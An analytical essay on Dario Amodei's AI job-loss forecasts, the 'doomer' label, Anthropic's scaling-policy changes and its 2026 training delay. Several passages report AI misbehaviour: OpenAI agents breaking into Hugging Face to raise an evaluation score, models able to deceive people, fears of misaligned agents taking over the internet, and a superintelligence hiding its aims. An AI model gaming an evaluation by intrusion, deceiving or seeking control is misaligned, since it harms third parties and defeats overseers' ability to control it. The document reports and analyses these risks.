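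The paper also acknowledges problems that are harder to dismiss. The gap shrinks in comparisons of occupations with similar levels of education. Something other than AI could be hurting educated young workers, or AI could be hurting them because it is best at work that requires a degree. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Earlier versions of the paper emphasized estimates that adjusted for changes at each firm, but these now depend more on how the calculation is set up. The paper describes its results as descriptive facts and doesn't claim to have measured AI's causal effect.

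The study is good evidence that young people in exposed occupations have fallen behind, and weaker evidence that AI is the reason. Even if AI explains the whole gap, 19% is well short of half. If the gap kept growing at the past year's rate of four percentage points in eleven months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. Amodei would object to this linear projection, since he argues that people underrate exponentials. So far, though, the gap has widened steadily, whereas Axios said the change would come "almost overnight".

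### McCrory's analysis

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, posted an essay in some tension with his chief executive's warnings. McCrory saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Unemployment had not risen among workers in the jobs where people most often use Claude to automate tasks, relative to workers in other jobs. But he found that hiring of young people in exposed occupations had weakened over the past year. "I don't expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year from now", he wrote, "at least not because of AI".

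McCrory's explanation is that models are still uneven. The Labor Department lists the tasks that make up each occupation, and Claude does not handle the full list for any occupation. People who know their field succeed more often with Claude and recover better when it makes a mistake. According to Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), McCrory also found that people were more likely to treat Claude as a "thought partner" after six months. He argued that experience with Claude wouldn't matter in this way if the model were good enough on its own.

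McCrory's result and the Stanford gap are compatible. Statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job isn't counted as an unemployed accountant or programmer, even if weak hiring in those occupations has shut them out. McCrory's figures are therefore strong evidence against mass layoffs but much weaker evidence about entry-level jobs, which were the first half of Amodei's claim. His own forecast runs to July 2027, and he acknowledged that AI capable of speeding up innovation could change the outcome.

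### Amodei's later versions

Amodei has restated the claim several times. In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, in a passage Axios quoted. "Will" is firmer than "could", but "disrupt" is much weaker than "wipe out", because a job can change greatly and still exist. The period is still one to five years, but counting from the essay's date moves its end from May 2030 to January 2031.

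According to saanyaojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei answered the objection that firms will adopt AI slowly by arguing that this only delays job losses, because new companies built around AI will replace those that hesitate. If so, existing firms' reports about their own headcount would be a poor guide to future job losses. It would also take longer for new companies to replace existing ones than for a company to leave its vacancies unfilled.

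In May 2026, at an Anthropic event for the financial industry, Amodei made a more hopeful argument. He said that "if you automate 90% of the job", everyone does the remaining 10%, which expands to fill the working day and makes people about ten times as productive. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) connects this with the Jevons paradox. In the 19th century, the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because people found more uses for cheaper power.

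Whether this saves jobs depends on demand. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains the argument using the example of a lawyer. If AI does 90% of the work on each case, one lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, and the profession keeps its size only if clients buy ten times as much legal work. If they buy five times as much, half the jobs go. If AI does 99% of the work, demand has to grow a hundredfold. The argument therefore gets weaker as models improve, as Amodei expects them to. He added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and might cause "this big disruption" anyway. Even so, this version of his forecast is weaker than the original, because it includes a way for most of the jobs to survive.

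A month later Amodei was gloomier, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this might be intrinsic to a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. The essay gives no percentage or date, so its warning is harder to test than what he told Axios. But the warning is more serious in one respect, because enduring job loss would leave many people permanently without work, whereas a spike in unemployment can pass.

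The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay uses unemployment rates as triggers for government action. It proposes one set of measures at about 5% unemployment, stronger income support at about 10%, and new forms of redistribution if unemployment passes its historical peaks. The current rate is below all of these levels. Anthropic did not give a probability for any of them.

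### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 Anthropic's economists published a model of what AI might do to the American economy by 2030. It treats each job as a bundle of tasks that AI can speed up, take over or leave unchanged, and allows for new tasks. The table gives the results for three scenarios, from Anthropic and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

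| Scenario | Share of tasks using AI | GDP compared with no AI | Unemployment | White-collar employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | Little effect | Little effect |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 4.6% | About 4% lower |
| Extreme | Nearly a third | 32% higher | Nearly 12% | More than 20% lower |

Only the extreme scenario reaches Amodei's unemployment range, near its lower end. Anthropic thinks this scenario would probably require AI that builds better AI, along with rapid adoption. In this scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year, faster than in the future Amodei described to Axios, yet unemployment is far below his 20%, mainly because many displaced workers find other jobs. As knowledge work gets cheaper, demand rises for work that AI can't do, such as nursing and construction, and some programmers and call-centre staff in the model move into it. How quickly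 people can change occupation is therefore one of the most important assumptions.

The scenarios weaken the original claim about unemployment, because Anthropic's own economists get to 10% only under their most drastic assumptions. The scenarios don't settle the claim about entry-level jobs, because the model has no separate category for them. If juniors held two-fifths of white-collar jobs and bore all the losses, a 20% fall in white-collar employment would eliminate half the junior jobs.

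The economists attached no probabilities to the three scenarios, and they left out recessions, financial crises and advanced robots, any of which could push unemployment higher. Some outside reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one already understated what the data show. Anton Korinek, one of the economists, told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities, spread and effects on productivity were growing.

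## The name "doomer" and the promise to slow down

Amodei's warnings about jobs and his calls for regulation had earned him the name "doomer," which he hated. In a profile of Amodei for Big Technology, Kantrowitz wrote that some people in Silicon Valley saw him as a "control-oriented 'doomer'" who wanted to slow AI down, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition. This description combines a view about AI's dangers with an accusation about Amodei's motives. Amodei blamed the name on people who cheer for acceleration on Twitter. None of the critics the profile quotes by name uses the word.

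### Huang, Nvidia and OpenAI

Huang questioned Amodei's motives after Amodei called for export controls on AI chips. Huang said Amodei considered AI "so scary that only they should do it", meaning Anthropic. When Kantrowitz raised this, Amodei called it "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" and denied ever suggesting that only Anthropic should build the technology.

Nvidia and OpenAI responded through spokespeople. Nvidia, which had just won a rollback of some of the controls, accused Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source", meaning he wanted rules that would favour his own company. OpenAI said AI should benefit everyone, "not just those who say it's too risky for anyone but themselves". It added that its decisions on partnerships, releases and funding had become standard across the industry, including at Anthropic. Amodei had left OpenAI partly over decisions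 of this kind, and Anthropic was by then seeking money from Gulf states it had once seemed keen to avoid.

Neither company produced a statement by Amodei that only Anthropic should build AI. Anthropic told Lichtenberg that he had never said so, and that he favoured a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too. This reply answers Huang better than it answers Nvidia, because a company with billions in funding can afford to comply with new rules more easily than a start-up can. Both sides also had money at stake, since export controls cost Nvidia sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

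### The cost of delay

Amodei's father, Riccardo, died in 2006 after a long illness. Within three or four years, a medical advance raised the cure rate for the disease from 50% to about 95%, enough to have saved about nine in ten of the patients who died before it. His father's death helped turn Amodei towards biology, and he later took up AI because he found the complexity of biology "beyond human scale".

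Amodei told Kantrowitz, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". He said he understood the benefits of AI better than almost anyone, and that he warned about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down". He argued that companies can keep going if they invest in safety early enough.

The story explains why Amodei sees delay as harmful, but not whether slowing down is worth that harm. That depends on how likely a disaster is and whether people could recover from it. Slower progress would postpone cures, but if people lost control of AI, they might never regain it. Amodei mentioned his father's death again in September 2026, at the start of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that calls for slower progress.

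### The race to the top

Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic wanted a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safety practice and publishes it, and the others come under pressure to copy it. In a race to the bottom, companies compete to release models as fast as possible, and everyone loses whoever wins. Amodei describes one source of the pressure to copy safety practices in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done this.

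His main example was the responsible scaling policy, which ties the training and release of stronger models to safety measures. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic also committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Amodei's theory worked on this point. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out, and California, New York and the European Union later required companies to publish such frameworks.

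Nearly seven months after the interview, Anthropic rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the industry, and introduces a safety roadmap of "public goals" rather than hard commitments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the pledge to pause was gone, and quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In return, Anthropic promised a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

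Anthropic gave other reasons: governments had been slow to act, a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards, and tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. The testing problem has continued. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's July 2026 models in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

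The race to the top has therefore spread measures that companies could adopt without losing much, such as publishing a safety framework or filtering out questions about weapons. It has not made it safe for a company to keep a promise to stop, and stopping would hurt a company more than any other measure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic's example has the most influence when it leads the field, but that its lead also pushes rivals to build superintelligence faster. Amodei concedes this tension but replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

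### The attack on two camps

Towards the end of the interview, Amodei called two groups "intellectually and morally unserious". One was investors, "sitting on $20 trillion of capital", who wanted no regulation for ten years and accused anyone worried about safety of wanting control. The other was "doomers", who he said claimed to know that nobody could build AI safely. He had read their arguments and found them "gobbledygook". He accepted that AI might endanger humanity as a whole, but thought it was nonsense to claim a logical proof that it can't be made safe.

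Amodei's description doesn't fit the best-known pessimists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that aligning a superintelligence was not impossible in principle, but that nobody knew how to do it and the first serious failure would leave no chance to try again. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should therefore prevent it. Amodei's description better fits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can control a superintelligence.

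In his January 2026 essay, Amodei returned to the subject, writing that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI but was speaking for himself, replied in an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *What Dario Amodei Misses in "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart complained that the essay defined doomerism as the belief that doom is inevitable. "If I thought it was inevitable, I would just be relaxing", he said. He also complained that the essay named nobody, so nobody could answer.

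Stewart put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90%. If someone built it tomorrow with current methods, he thought the chance of disaster would be over 90%. The first figure is lower mainly because he hopes people won't build it that way, which makes sense only if he thinks they still have a choice.

Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about whether developers can solve the problems as they go. He described AI development as a "multi-step game", in which companies build a somewhat stronger model, test it more intensively and learn to control it before the next step. He said that control had improved with every model Anthropic released. This approach works as long as tests reveal the problems and people can recover from the ones that tests miss. Calling the opposing arguments gobbledygook doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that a superintelligence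 could hide its aims and that nobody would get a second chance.

### Whether the name fits Amodei

If a doomer is someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe, Amodei isn't one, though he thinks the danger is large. At an Axios event in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), recalled that Amodei had repeatedly given figures of about 15 to 25%. These estimates are separate from his similar figure for a stall and well below Stewart's, and "really badly" could include outcomes that people survive.

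If the word means someone who thinks safe AI is impossible, it doesn't fit Amodei either, but it also excludes Yudkowsky, Soares and Stewart.

The name "doomer" fits Amodei best if it means someone who wants to slow AI down. In 2025 he was angry at hearing people say "This guy's a doomer, he wants to slow things down". Fourteen months later he wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His explanation is that the models have changed. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because studying the alignment of such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them during a slowdown. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

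### The promise and the training delay

Amodei had told Kantrowitz that if models got "a few years ahead" and developers had only the alignment techniques of July 2025, he would "definitely be advocating for us to slow down a lot". A moment earlier he had put it more strongly: with much more powerful models and no better techniques, he would tell everyone, even China, to stop, though he doubted that China would listen.

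Amodei's promise is a forecast of his own conduct, and a fairly easy one to fulfil, because it commits him only to arguing for a slowdown, not to slowing Anthropic down. He told Kantrowitz that if one company slowed down, its competitors and America's adversaries would carry on.

By the summer of 2026, others in the AI industry had joined Amodei in discussing a slowdown. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop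 ways to control the pace.

Amodei made his own call for a slowdown on 12 September. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, agreeing limits among democracies, and seeking an agreement with China.

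On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protection against theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects including alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research aimed at making AI more capable. Amodei wants a law that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a government agency lengthen it.

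Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be true of the setback to Anthropic, but the effect on when dangerous AI arrives looks much smaller. The table gives estimates from *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026). Both use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

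| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days until superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |

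Lifland's median estimate for the pretraining delay, which he thinks is slightly too low, is only 5 to 7% of the six weeks. It is that small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, and researchers can use existing models for it. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post also wondered whether Anthropic had reached a point in its normal cycle where it would have spent the computing power on later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily check.

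### Whether he kept the promise

Taken literally, Amodei's condition has not been met. Sixteen months is less than "a few years", and alignment research has made some progress, although models may have advanced more than he expected in that time. On this reading, the promise is untested and may remain so, because almost any new technique would mean that developers no longer had "only" those of 2025.

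A more natural reading is that he would call for a slowdown if alignment fell well behind capabilities. There is some evidence that it has. In October 2026, three METR researchers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's own report. If they are right, the risk will grow as models improve unless alignment improves too. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling responsibly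 at full speed "for much longer".

On that reading, Amodei has kept most of his promise. He is publicly advocating a slowdown, and Anthropic has accepted a delay that he never promised. But he may not be advocating slowing down "a lot". He wrote that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not gain that much time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

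RogerDearnaley defended Amodei's refusal to have Anthropic stop alone with a calculation. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI first, and 60% if a less careful rival does. If Anthropic stops and the rival doesn't, that chance falls by 20 points. This holds only if the rival carries on. Lifland argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly because that would show China that America was serious about negotiating a joint slowdown.

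Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. He didn't say what evidence would convince him.
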